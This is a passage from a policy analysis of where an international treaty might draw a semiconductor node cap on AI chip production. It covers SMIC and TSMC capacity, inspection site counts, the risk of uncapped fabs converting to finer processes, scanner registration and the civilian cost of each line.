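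The two estimates may differ because one counts capacity and the other counts output. A fab can take many months to reach full output after its machines are installed. Ordinary spare capacity is a less likely explanation, since SMIC used 97.3% of its total capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7% in the second, though it doesn't publish the rate for its advanced production lines. The difference between the estimates matters a lot if the line is set at 5nm. If every wafer went to chips like the A100 at 50% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 2.4 million H100-equivalents a year, and 60,000 would supply about 7 million. A shortage of memory would hold production far below either number. A drafter should probably still plan for the higher figure, because a cap would give China a strong reason to raise output to capacity.

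The target of 500,000 more wafers by 2030 looks out of reach, since it equals about half of all existing capacity at 7nm and finer. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November 2026 that some equipment orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Nikkei Asia also notes doubts about the target because of US export controls. The goal of 100,000 is more plausible, since it is only a quarter above what Patel and colleagues expect for 2027.

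Capacity at 14nm is harder to estimate. In 2020, SMIC had only just begun making small numbers of 14nm chips, about five years behind the leaders, according to Khan and Flynn's *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. The company doesn't break down its capacity by node, and the estimates by Patel and colleagues start at 7nm. So the 436,000 wafers a month left after subtracting its advanced capacity include an unknown amount of 14nm production. A cap drawn at 16nm would cover that production, but one drawn at 7nm would not.

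SMIC also has more customers for 7nm than it can serve. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this shortage as a more immediate limit on China's AI chips than the skill of the country's designers. Nikkei Asia reports that central and local governments help decide who gets capacity, with Huawei first, followed by designers such as Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Moore Threads. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC has used the shortage to raise prices. SMIC has also shifted capacity towards Chinese buyers, who provided 90.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026).

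The queue means SMIC has no spare capacity, so a process-wide cap at 7nm that held it below its present output would hurt immediately. A cap at 5nm would probably not lead SMIC to export many AI chips at first, since Chinese customers would take nearly all of them.

SMIC could still make many more AI chips without adding machines. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's AI chips needed at most 20,000 wafers a month in their baseline forecast. SMIC used much of its remaining capacity for phone processors, whose smaller dies have better yields. Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo can buy their processors from TSMC, so SMIC could switch phone capacity to AI chips if the government asked.

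Other Chinese companies are moving towards 7nm. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, used to make only mature chips but has now joined the effort, with some technical help from Huawei. Nikkei Asia also describes two Huawei-linked companies in southern China: PengXinWei, which runs research and pilot lines, and Dongguan Guangmao, which aims to make chips finer than 10nm. In 2025 Patel and colleagues cited reports that Huawei's own network of fabs could outproduce SMIC in 2026. There is little sign of this so far, and in August 2026 James still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry. But fabs that supply only Huawei could grow without appearing in the foundry statistics.

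### How the inspection list grows

The next table estimates how many logic fab sites inspectors would have to cover on the capped side of each line. It counts a company's fabs in the same city as one site, and includes plants due to start production by the end of 2027. The list of companies comes mainly from *Fab Tracker Q226* and Nikkei Asia. The numbers are rough, and the Chinese ones are the least certain.

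| Line at | Sites | States | Sites added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm | About 11 | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, Ireland, Japan | TSMC in Taiwan and Arizona; Samsung in South Korea and Texas; Intel in Oregon, Arizona and Ireland; Rapidus in Japan |
| 7nm | About 18 | The same, plus China and Israel | TSMC in Taichung; Intel in Israel; SMIC in Shanghai and Beijing; Hua Hong; two Huawei-linked companies |
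| 16nm | About 24 | The same, plus Germany | GlobalFoundries in New York; older Samsung sites in Texas and South Korea; TSMC in Nanjing, Kumamoto and Dresden |

Moving the line from 5nm to 16nm roughly doubles the number of sites and adds three states, neither of which would strain an international inspectorate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible within a year, using resident inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and stock audits. They warn that compute monitoring in general may be politically difficult because of the access it requires.

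Moving the line from 5nm to 7nm is the most difficult step because of access. At 5nm, every site is in Taiwan or in a state friendly to the United States. At 7nm, inspectors would need to enter Chinese fabs, including some that Huawei supports and that may not welcome visitors from a US-led body. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC doesn't describe any of its facilities as advanced, so if inspectors relied on companies to declare their capped fabs, the list could begin with no Chinese fabs on it. The treaty would have to name those fabs or let inspectors choose sites themselves.

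The list would grow much faster beyond 16nm. A line at 28nm, like the one in the MIRI draft, would bring in UMC's plants in Taiwan and Singapore and a large number of Chinese foundry fabs. Across the whole industry, SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) covers more than 1,600 facilities, including over 145 that have yet to open. Inspectors would not need to visit most of those under any of the three lines. But if they also had to check that 28nm fabs were not moving to finer processes, they would need at least occasional access to some plants outside the cap.

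The list will also change during the life of a treaty. Han (2026), in *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035*, quotes a SEMI executive who counts nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030. TSMC plans a 3nm fab in Kumamoto for 2028, so a line at 5nm would cover that site as well. The treaty should add new fabs automatically, because a fixed list would be out of date within two years.

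The word "logic" needs to appear in the rule too. Memory makers name their nodes on a different scale, and Winbond, a Taiwanese company, is preparing to make DRAM on a process it calls 16nm. A line at 16nm that didn't mention logic could put ordinary memory plants on the inspection list by accident.

### Who gives up what

Governments have not yet negotiated over a line of this kind, so the judgements here about their interests are inferences from the fabs they own. These judgements apply most strongly to a process-wide cap, because an AI-chip cap at the same node would burden every party less.

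Taiwan would give up the most under a line at 5nm. TSMC leads the industry because of the processes the line would restrict, and a cap would stop it from using new capacity it is now paying for. The United States would lose some production, since TrendForce expected it to have 17% of the world's advanced capacity by 2027, more than half of that in plants owned by TSMC and Samsung. It would lose more from slower growth at Nvidia and other chip designers that buy TSMC's wafers. South Korea would lose output at Samsung, and it would sell less HBM because fewer AI processors would be made.

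China would give up nothing at first under a density rule, since its best process, N+3, falls just outside the cap. It would lose the right to expand freely on its next process, N+4, if SMIC reaches the density analysts expect. In exchange, the rule would cap its rivals' best chips while SMIC kept growing. The United States would find this very hard to accept, having spent years using export controls to achieve the opposite.

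Most of the world's 7nm capacity is probably outside China, though, so the imbalance is smaller than it looks. SMIC has at most about 60,000 of the 700,000 wafers a month at 5nm and 7nm. If even a fifth of the rest is 7nm class, then TSMC, Intel and Samsung have around 130,000 wafers a month that a line at 5nm would not restrict, about twice SMIC's capacity. They also have better yields and easier access to HBM. A line at 5nm would therefore let Nvidia go back to 7nm as well as letting China expand.

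A line at 7nm looks more even, because the cap would cover each side's best process. China would still contribute only about 6% of the restricted wafer capacity, but this would be a far larger share of its own AI industry, because SMIC's 7nm-class lines are its main domestic source of AI chips. The cap would also apply only to new chips, leaving in place the United States' share of the world's installed AI computing capacity, which is more than 70% according to Patel and colleagues. China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a larger quota than its present output would justify, access to some foreign AI chips, or a matching limit on the use of existing ones.

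The formula for quotas may matter to China as much as where the line is drawn. If each country's quota reflected its capacity in 2026, China would get about 6% of the total on Patel and colleagues' estimate and less than 2% on Nikkei Asia's. An equal split with the United States would allow SMIC to keep expanding for years. Quotas based on capacity also favor countries that build the most before the baseline date, and China would have a stronger claim if it reached its goal of 100,000 wafers a month by then. Scher and colleagues include a production limit in their draft treaty partly to stop countries from accumulating spare capacity that would let them break out of the agreement quickly. A baseline date should therefore fall before negotiations become public.

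A line at 16nm would take away China's fallback of stacking memory on 14nm logic, as in Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000. It would also cover TSMC's 16nm fab in Nanjing. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have 16/14/12nm fabs too, but their AI companies hardly depend on them, so moving the line from 7nm to 16nm would set back AI in those countries much less than in China. The move would also bring in Germany and more of Japan's chip industry, where TSMC's new plants are meant largely for carmakers and other industrial customers. The German and Japanese governments subsidised those plants to secure supplies of ordinary chips, and would probably insist on an exemption or a cap that covers only AI chips.

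Even with the line at 16nm, most of China's chip industry would stay uncapped. At least three-quarters of SMIC's capacity would probably be exempt, unless the company has more capacity at 14nm than at 7nm. Leaving older nodes uncapped may be the best incentive the other parties can offer China. Chinese policy treats 28nm as an advanced technology and encourages foreign investment in it, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the government has aimed for domestic production to meet 80% of the country's demand for chips by 2030. A treaty that guaranteed China's freedom to expand at 28nm would protect much of that plan.

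The United States might object to the same guarantee. In December 2025 its trade representative found that China's policies on mature-node chips unfairly harmed American industry, and set a tariff of 0% until June 2027 to leave time for a deal. A cap at 16nm would not address that complaint and could make the problem worse, since Chinese subsidies that can no longer fund advanced capacity might go to 28nm instead. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* (2026) projects that mainland foundries will have about 30% of the world's foundry capacity by 2031 even without a cap. American negotiators would have to decide whether limiting China's AI chips was worth strengthening its position in chips for cars and appliances.

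## Testing whether uncapped fabs can move across the line

A node line limits AI chips only if uncapped fabs stay on uncapped processes. A 28nm fab and a 7nm fab can print their finest layers with the same machines, immersion DUV scanners, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer so that they can print smaller features. So a government could sign a cap, open its 7nm fabs to inspectors and convert a 28nm fab somewhere else. How hard the conversion would be depends on where the cap draws the line.

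### How a 28nm scanner prints 7nm layers

The best immersion scanner can print lines about 76nm apart in a single exposure, measured from centre to centre. The tightest wires on a 28nm chip are about 90nm apart, so one exposure is enough. On SMIC's N+3 process, Ahmad and Wagner measured wires 32.5nm apart in the lowest metal layer, and 38nm and 40nm apart in the next two.

Fabs can print such layers with self-aligned double patterning, which works in five steps:

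1. The scanner prints a row of temporary lines at a spacing it can manage, such as 80nm.
2. A deposition machine coats the lines with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it on the sides of each line.
4. The fab dissolves the temporary lines. Two thin walls of film remain for each original line, now 40nm apart, and they act as a stencil for the layer below.
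5. Further exposures cut the long lines into the separate pieces that the circuit needs.

Repeating the coating and etching on the walls gives four lines for each printed one. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC does this for the 32.5nm layer, which is too fine for double patterning, and that it uses double patterning for the next two. From the fifth metal layer up, the wires are at least 80nm apart, so a single exposure can print them. A fab therefore needs multi-patterning for only a minority of its layers, though those layers determine density.

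The extra steps in multi-patterning leave less room for alignment error. In N+3's lowest metal layer, the wires are 21.5 to 24nm wide, which leaves gaps of about 10nm. If a later exposure lands 3nm off target, it uses up nearly a third of that gap. Small losses at each step also compound. If multi-patterning adds 40 steps and each spoils 1% of the remaining dies, those steps alone reduce the yield to 67%.

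Yields are lowest for large AI dies. Tom's Hardware reports that four out of five dies SMIC makes for the AI chip designer Cambricon miss their targets, although Cambricon could sell some of them as weaker products. Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. Epoch AI notes that the processor dies in Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, measure about 400mm², down from 665mm² in the previous model. Under the simple defect model used earlier, a process that yields 20% at 665mm² would yield 38% at 400mm².

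Multi-patterning also takes up scanner time. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, estimate that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They also cite an estimate that SMIC's 5nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. That estimate comes from a press report published in March 2025, when SMIC was still developing the process, so it is more a forecast than a measurement.

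Even those costs might not deter a government. If the extra 40 to 50% applies to each wafer, a working die the size of an H100's would cost about $2,000, based on CSET's 2020 price for a TSMC 5nm wafer. The same die from TSMC would cost about $390 at 70% yield. A phone maker could hardly accept a fivefold increase, but it would matter less for an AI chip, since buyers paid at least $26,000 for a finished H100.

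### What else a fab has to change

A 28nm fab that started multi-patterning would probably run short of etching and deposition machines before scanners, since each round of patterning needs more etching and deposition. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, citing a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that SMIC overcame a bottleneck in scaling up 7nm production by acquiring American deposition machines and other tools.

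The fab also needs better metrology equipment, which checks line widths and alignment between steps. Errors of two or three nanometres matter little at 28nm but can ruin a 7nm die. After lithography tools, this may be the hardest equipment for China to replace. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) lists high-end metrology among the areas where China's gap still matters most.

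Process knowledge is harder to count than machines. A planar fab has never made a fin, and N+3's fins are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide. Engineers normally spend years adjusting hundreds of steps to make such fins reliably, but a fab can skip much of that work if another company shares its recipes. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction.

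Conversion would also displace ordinary chips. A 7nm wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, roughly twice as many as a 28nm wafer, so a converted fab would finish at most about half as many wafers with the same scanners. SMIC's fabs are nearly full, so its existing customers would notice the drop in supply.

### How long conversion has taken

The clearest current case is Hua Hong's Fab 6 in Shanghai, which makes 22nm and 28nm logic chips. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the group was preparing a 7nm process there. Development began in 2025, and the plan was to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, so going from the start of development to small-scale production would take between one and two years. Biren, a Chinese designer that lost access to TSMC, was already using the line to prototype a chip.

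Hua Hong had help from Huawei and from domestic toolmakers, including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier. In December 2025, Hua Hong's listed company also announced plans to raise 7.56 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, for upgrades and research. Reuters could not find out how efficient the line was or which major equipment suppliers took part, so the case doesn't show that a fab can convert using only the machines it already has.

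SMIC moved at a similar speed from a more advanced starting point. It had barely begun 14nm production in 2020 and was selling 7nm chips by 2022. It took about three more years to get from its first 7nm process to N+3.

Whoever enforces a cap would have to detect a conversion within that time. Fab 6's 7nm work had been under way for two to fifteen months before Reuters made it public. By two months later, the US Commerce Department had reportedly sent letters about it to several fab equipment makers, according to DIGITIMES. Governments may have known earlier, but a treaty body without access to intelligence could easily miss the first year.

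A few thousand wafers a month is enough to matter. If a fab made 3,000 a month, all for chips like the A100, and only 20% of the dies worked, it would produce about 140,000 H100-equivalents a year, provided it could get the memory. Slow production helps inspectors. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor. Capped wafers would spend much of that time inside the fab, so inspectors who came every quarter and could pull wafers from the line would have a good chance of finding some.

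### How much the scanners could produce

AEI calculates that the scanners Chinese companies bought in 2024 alone could support several million 7nm-class wafers. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide that year, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its immersion sales, so they probably received about 90. Running non-stop at 275 wafers an hour, one scanner could make 2.4 million passes a year (a pass is one exposure of a whole wafer), and 90 scanners could make about 216 million.

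The number of wafers the scanners can process is their total passes divided by the passes each wafer needs. AEI gives more than 80 lithography steps per wafer, of which about a dozen need double or quadruple patterning. Double patterning adds 12 passes and quadruple patterning adds 36, for a total of 92 to 116. At 100 passes per wafer, the 90 scanners could process 2.2 million wafers a year, or 180,000 a month. AEI's figure of several million is somewhat higher, perhaps because fabs print their coarser layers on cheaper machines.

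The table compares this ceiling with estimates of real production. The output figure comes from TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which repeats Nikkei's reporting. The last row is based on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, each with two processor dies. That row also applies Cambricon's 20% yield and assumes that SMIC makes all the dies.

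| | 300mm wafers per month |
|---|---|
| Ceiling for the 90 scanners bought in 2024 | 180,000 |
| The same scanners at half that rate | 90,000 |
| SMIC's capacity at 7nm and finer in 2026 (Patel and colleagues) | 60,000 |
| China's output at 7nm and 5nm, early 2026 (TrendForce) | Under 20,000 |
| Wafers needed for Huawei's 2026 AI chips | 11,000 |

One year's purchases could therefore support at least three times SMIC's advanced capacity, or 1.5 times at a more realistic rate of use. China has several hundred immersion scanners in total, according to AEI. If scanners were the only limit, SMIC would be making far more 7nm wafers than it is.

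This is partly because most of these scanners are probably making ordinary chips. Low yields and shortages of other equipment also contribute, and memory is the tightest limit for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. The others rely on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, or on slower types of memory.

AEI argues that China's scanners can almost certainly print the 1.6 million dies that Huawei is aiming for in 2026. This is very likely true, but the target is a weak test of SMIC's capacity because, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, it includes dies that Huawei already had in stock. Fedasiuk and Torres argue for tighter US export controls, which gives them a reason to emphasise what the scanners could do, though they describe the 2.4 million passes as a theoretical ceiling.

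The scanners are already in place, so halting new sales would not stop a 28nm fab from converting. But it would limit how many fabs could convert without cutting ordinary production.

### Which lines have a physical barrier

The table compares what an uncapped fab would have to change to cross each line, and what it would gain. The compute figures are based on the earlier wafer estimates but assume lower yields after the switch, because the process would be new to the fab.

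| Line at | Change needed | Physical barrier | H100-equivalents per wafer before | H100-equivalents per wafer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm | EUV, or quadruple patterning on more layers | Partial | 9.8 (7nm, 50% yield) | 12 (5nm, 20% yield) |
| 7nm | More multi-patterning | None | 5.5 (12nm, 70% yield) | 3.9 to 9.8 (7nm, 20 to 50% yield) |
| 16nm | FinFETs and some double patterning | New transistor type, but no new kind of scanner | 1.0 (custom 28nm chip, 70% yield) | 3.9 (12nm, 50% yield) |

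China's lack of EUV machines is a barrier, but only just beyond the 5nm class. An EUV machine costs $150 million to $400 million, and the Dutch government has barred exports to China since 2019. But SMIC's next process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5nm without one. Ahmad and Wagner expect that SMIC would have to shrink the cells by 13%, move the gates closer together and probably use quadruple patterning on at least one more metal layer. They think each change is plausible by itself, but that combining them would be much harder. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5nm equivalent until at least the end of the decade.

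Low yields might do more than the lack of EUV to deter SMIC from crossing a 5nm line. If SMIC's yield were 50% at 7nm and only 20% at 5nm, breaking the treaty would give it about a quarter more compute per wafer. TSMC would gain much more, because it already uses EUV in its 6nm process, which a 5nm line leaves uncapped, and has years of experience with 5nm. Inspectors would need to watch TSMC's 7nm-class plants at least as closely as SMIC's.

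A line at 7nm is the easiest to cross. A 14nm fab already makes FinFETs and has immersion scanners, so it mainly needs more multi-patterning and the equipment for it. After converting, it might at first get less compute from each wafer, but the chips would be faster and use less power. China may not have many 14nm fabs to convert. Tom's Hardware puts the country's total 2026 capacity for 22nm and finer nodes, including its 7nm lines, at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or a little more.

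To cross a line at 16nm, an uncapped fab would have to learn to make a new kind of transistor. Inspectors could see that transistor under a microscope, so this line gives them a clearer sign of cheating than the other two. But a fab could still cheat without a new kind of scanner, because the tightest wires on TSMC's 16nm process are 64nm apart, well within reach of double patterning. Hua Hong's Fab 6 suggests that a planar fab can switch to the new transistor within two years if it has a partner that already knows how. The gain from cheating is also the largest in the table, at about four times the compute per wafer.

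### Controlling tools by what they can do

US export controls restrict much of this equipment based on the chips the buyer intends to make. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the 2022 rules effectively banned sales to Chinese companies of 11 types of equipment used only for advanced chips. A much longer list of "node-agnostic" tools, which serve both old and new processes, remained available to any Chinese fab that stayed on older nodes. SMIC's 28nm plants, for example, could buy machines that its 14nm plants could not.

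The weakness is that owners can move their machines or put them to a different use. In 2024, Patel and colleagues described a Huawei-linked start-up, Pengjin, that was building a fab across the street from PengXinWei. The US government restricted PengXinWei but not Pengjin, which could import nearly all the equipment a 7nm fab needs. Patel and colleagues concluded that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable.

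AEI proposes controlling lithography machines by their capability rather than by the buyer's declared node. Regulators would set thresholds for measurable features, such as wavelength, lens aperture, alignment accuracy and use of immersion, so nobody would have to prove what the buyer intended. AEI also wants governments to refuse sales to China by default and to stop ASML from servicing capable machines already there. The machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, so ending service could reduce existing capacity as well as future growth.

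A cap could use the same idea without singling out China. The main advantage is that an inspector could identify a fab capable of 7nm production before it made any 7nm wafers.

The objection to restricting all immersion scanners is that ordinary 28nm fabs rely on them too. CSIS lists immersion DUV as the second most advanced of five classes of lithography, after EUV, but it came into use in the mid-2000s, well before 7nm. A treaty that restricted it would also restrict the expansion of 28nm capacity, which all three lines are supposed to leave free. AEI discusses the cost to ASML, which earned nearly $12 billion from China in 2024, and the risk of Chinese retaliation, but it doesn't estimate the cost to buyers of 28nm chips.

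AEI says that its thresholds would catch only scanners that a fab could adapt for advanced nodes. Alignment accuracy seems the most promising measure, because multi-patterning requires more accurate alignment than 28nm production does. But AEI reports that Chinese fabs have upgraded scanners after delivery, so a threshold would have to cover upgrade parts and software as well as complete machines. It would also have to cover Chinese-made scanners, because AEI reports that SMIC has been testing one designed for 28nm and now uses it for 7nm, and possibly 5nm, chips.

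Registering scanners looks better for a treaty than denying them to fabs. Fabs could keep buying immersion scanners for 28nm work if each machine had a declared location and kept a log of its exposures. Inspectors could divide the exposures by the number of finished wafers. A rise from about 40 per wafer towards 100 would be strong evidence of multi-patterning, except in memory fabs, which use it for ordinary products. Patel and colleagues note that advanced fab equipment already sends data to its makers, but that Chinese law prevents US companies from sharing this data with foreign parties. China would therefore have to make an exception for the inspectors.

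### Covert fabs

A government could try to build a secret fab instead of converting a declared one. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can do this for frontier AI chips today, because the fab would be too large and complex, and expect this to remain true for the next few years. They think covert fabs will become feasible as the amount of compute needed to break an agreement falls. But they expect hidden data centres to become a problem sooner, because a data centre is smaller than the fab that supplies it.

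The number of wafers needed to supply a prohibited training run depends heavily on the threshold, which varies widely among existing proposals. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the loosest bans those above 10²⁷. At 40% of peak speed, 100 H100-equivalents would reach the lower limit in about ten months, and 100,000 would reach the higher one in the same time. A fab making chips like the A100 at 20% yield would need about 26 wafers to supply the smaller cluster and 26,000 to supply the larger.

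A lower threshold reduces the number of wafers, but a fab that makes only 26 wafers at 7nm still needs nearly every type of machine that a full-size plant has, though far fewer of each. Secretly running those wafers through a declared research line, or mixing them into an uncapped fab's production, would be easier than building a secret fab and is probably a more serious threat to a cap.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which would help against both. Of the eight proposals they compare, only the two that include a production cap also restrict exports of fab equipment. Export records alone would be a poor starting point, because owners can move machines after delivery. The treaty would need a full inventory of immersion scanners when it took effect, including any still in warehouses.

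## Pricing the civilian cost of capping each process

The fabs that make AI chips also make many other products. In 2025 TSMC manufactured 12,682 products for 534 customers, and only a few were AI processors. The cost of capping a process depends on which other products use it and how easily their makers could manage without it.

### What fabs make on each process

TSMC's accounts are the best public guide because the company publishes its revenue by node. The revenue figures in the table are each node's 2025 share, from the quarterly report TSMC (2026), multiplied by the company's total revenue of $122.4 billion, as given by Manufacturing Dive. The products listed for each node come mainly from TSMC's annual report.

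| Process class | Share of TSMC's wafer revenue, 2025 | Approximate value | Products besides AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm and finer | 60% | $73 billion | Premium phone processors, PC and server processors, network chips, driver-assistance chips |
| 7nm class | 14% | $17 billion | Mid-range phone processors, game consoles, 5G equipment, wearables, car computers |
| 16/12nm class, with 20nm | 7% | $9 billion | 4G and 5G radio chips, car radar, network switches, programmable chips, some controllers |
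| 28nm and older | 19% | $23 billion | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips, controllers, image sensors, display drivers, power chips |

Similar products can fall on different sides of a line. Sony's PlayStation 5 has used 7nm and 6nm processors, while Nintendo's Switch 2 uses a Samsung 8nm chip, so a line at 7nm would cap one console and not the other. A line at 16nm would cap Amlogic's 12nm processors for streaming boxes but not the digital-television chips that TSMC lists on its 22nm process. Cars use chips from every class in the table. AMD's desktop processors combine 5nm computing dies with a 6nm die that handles connections, so either a 5nm or a 7nm cap could delay the same PC.

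Revenue shares understate the older nodes' share of wafers. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC shipped 3.96 million wafers and earned $33.7 billion, or about $8,500 per wafer. If wafers sold at CSET's 2020 prices of about $4,000 for 16/12nm and $17,000 for 5nm, 16/12nm would make up about 14% of TSMC's wafers and 5nm about 16%, even though 5nm brings in five times as much revenue.

TSMC also has an unusually advanced product mix. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) reports that SMIC got 44% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 from consumer electronics, 17% from phones, 16% from computers and tablets, and 17% from industrial and car chips. Judging by TSMC's small automotive business, industrial and car chips provide about 5% of its revenue, so a process-wide cap at SMIC would affect a rather different set of buyers than one at TSMC.

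Many of those buyers would not know in advance that a cap affected them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* surveyed 97 companies that put chips in their products, with combined revenue of nearly $3 trillion, and found that 44% could not tell whether any of those chips came from Chinese-owned foundries. One company explained that its systems might not record a chip's process node. Before capping a whole process, governments would probably have to trace its products through the chip designers, who know which node each chip uses.

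### How a shortage of wafers would reach buyers

Higher wafer prices alone would do little harm. A 16/12nm wafer holds about 1,200 working chips of 50mm² at 90% yield, so the silicon in each chip costs roughly $3.40 at CSET's wafer price. If a cap raised that price by 30%, each chip would cost about $1 more. The same percentage increase would add about $9 to the cost of a 100mm² phone processor on 5nm, which a phone maker would notice but which is a small part of the price of a phone that needs such a processor.

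The larger problem is who would get the wafers. A 5nm wafer yields about 43 H100s, which together sell for at least $1.1 million. The same wafer would yield about 580 phone processors, which would have to sell for more than $1,900 each to bring in as much. AI designers have to pay for memory and packaging out of that $1.1 million, but they could still easily outbid phone makers. If a process-wide cap let customers bid freely, phone and PC makers would therefore lose wafers long before AI designers lost many. To prevent this, a treaty would have to reserve wafers for each use, and it would then lose the simpler inspections of a process-wide cap.

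AI is taking a larger share of TSMC's sales but has not yet displaced phones. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, PCs and consoles, rose from 51% of revenue in 2024 to 66% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC, while phones fell from 35% to 22%. But phone revenue that quarter was about $8.9 billion, the same as the quarterly average for 2025. Higher prices may hide some loss of phone wafers, but most of AI's growth seems to have come from new capacity. Under a cap that froze the number of wafers, each additional AI wafer would have to come from another customer.

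A company that lost its place in the queue could redesign its chip for an uncapped node. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated in 2018 that designing a chip cost about $51 million at 28nm, $106 million at 16nm, $298 million at 7nm and $542 million at 5nm. These figures cover large, complex chips and include software. Khazraee and colleagues estimated only $8.6 million for a simple 16nm deep-learning chip. Most redesigns would cost between these two estimates, and moving an existing design to an older node should cost less than starting again. A phone company selling 50 million units could absorb even $298 million, or $6 per phone, but a maker of hospital scanners that sells a few thousand a year could not.

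Redesigning chips also takes time, especially for cars, because car chips must pass reliability tests that aren't required of phone chips. Customers began submitting designs for TSMC's automotive 5nm process in 2023, and some of those chips reached volume production in 2025. If a cap took effect within a year of signing, carmakers would have no new designs ready, but with three years' notice many of them could switch to an uncapped process.

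The older node also needs enough capacity for the redesigned chips, which take up more silicon. *Defying Moore* estimates that the same circuit takes 1.8 times as much area on 7nm as on 5nm, and 2.5 times as much on 12nm as on 7nm. If the cap were drawn at 16nm, the affected products would move to 28nm and 22nm, where most of the new capacity is Chinese. SIA (2025), the trade body for US chip companies, reports that many chip designers without their own fabs already worry about the lack of mature-node investment outside China.

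Everyday devices would use more energy too, though the total would be small. A circuit moved from 5nm to 7nm uses about 42% more power. If the processor accounts for a third of a phone's energy use, a battery that lasted 24 hours would last about 21. Across a billion phones with 15 watt-hour batteries, charged daily, this would add about 90 megawatts of continuous electricity demand, less than a third of what xAI's Colossus uses. Moving the same processor to 12nm would cut battery life to less than 17 hours and make the die 4.5 times as large. Phone makers would probably remove features rather than accept that.

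### Why one cheap chip can stop a car

The average car in the Bureau of Industry and Security survey contains more than 1,700 chips, and a factory can't finish the car if it lacks one that the brakes or engine need. If 1,700 deliveries each had an independent 99.9% chance of arriving on time, all of them would arrive on time only 18% of the time. The real risk of a missing chip is lower because deliveries come in batches and factories keep some stock, but the calculation shows why a shortage of very few parts can matter so much.

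Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* explains that buyers can usually switch suppliers of power and analog chips fairly easily, because these chips don't run software. Microcontrollers, the small processors that control parts such as window motors and airbags, are harder to replace, since each supplier's chip needs its own software and often its own packaging. Even for simple chips, buyers can switch only if another fab can make them. US chip suppliers told the Bureau that no other foundry was available for 31% of the chips that Chinese-owned foundries made for them.

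### The car-chip shortage of 2020 to 2022

Carmakers cancelled chip orders in early 2020 when the pandemic closed their showrooms. Makers of laptops and other electronics took the capacity, and when car sales recovered, the carmakers had to wait behind them for chips, many of which cost a few dollars or less. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the car industry would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year than planned and lose $210 billion in revenue, or about $27,000 for each missing vehicle.

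Chip buyers had too little stock to cover the shortfall. The US Commerce Department found that their median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Some carmakers finished cars without features such as heated seats, according to Rhodium Group. Prices also rose for household appliances and medical devices, whose makers bought far fewer chips than carmakers and had less influence over suppliers.

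The 2021 chip shortage shows that a shortage of wafers can quickly become a shortage of finished products, and that the final loss can be much larger than the value of the chips. It is weaker evidence about a cap at 16nm or finer. According to the Commerce Department, the scarcest controllers and analog chips came mainly from processes at 40nm and older, which all three lines leave uncapped. The industry also sold a record number of chips in 2021, so the cause was a jump in demand that buyers had failed to predict. Governments could announce a cap years ahead, which would give carmakers time to build stocks and sign firm contracts. Carmakers might be slow to do so because holding stock is expensive, but they would have the warning they lacked in 2021.

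### The Nexperia dispute of 2025

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, sells more than 100 billion simple parts a year for about $2 billion, so its average part costs around two cents. In late September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the company's management, citing concerns about governance and the security of supply. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package about 70% of its products.

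Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico before the end of October and cut output in the United States and Canada. In November it estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual operating profit by about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. This one customer's loss equals about half of Nexperia's annual revenue. China began to allow exports again in November, before the dispute over control of Nexperia had ended.

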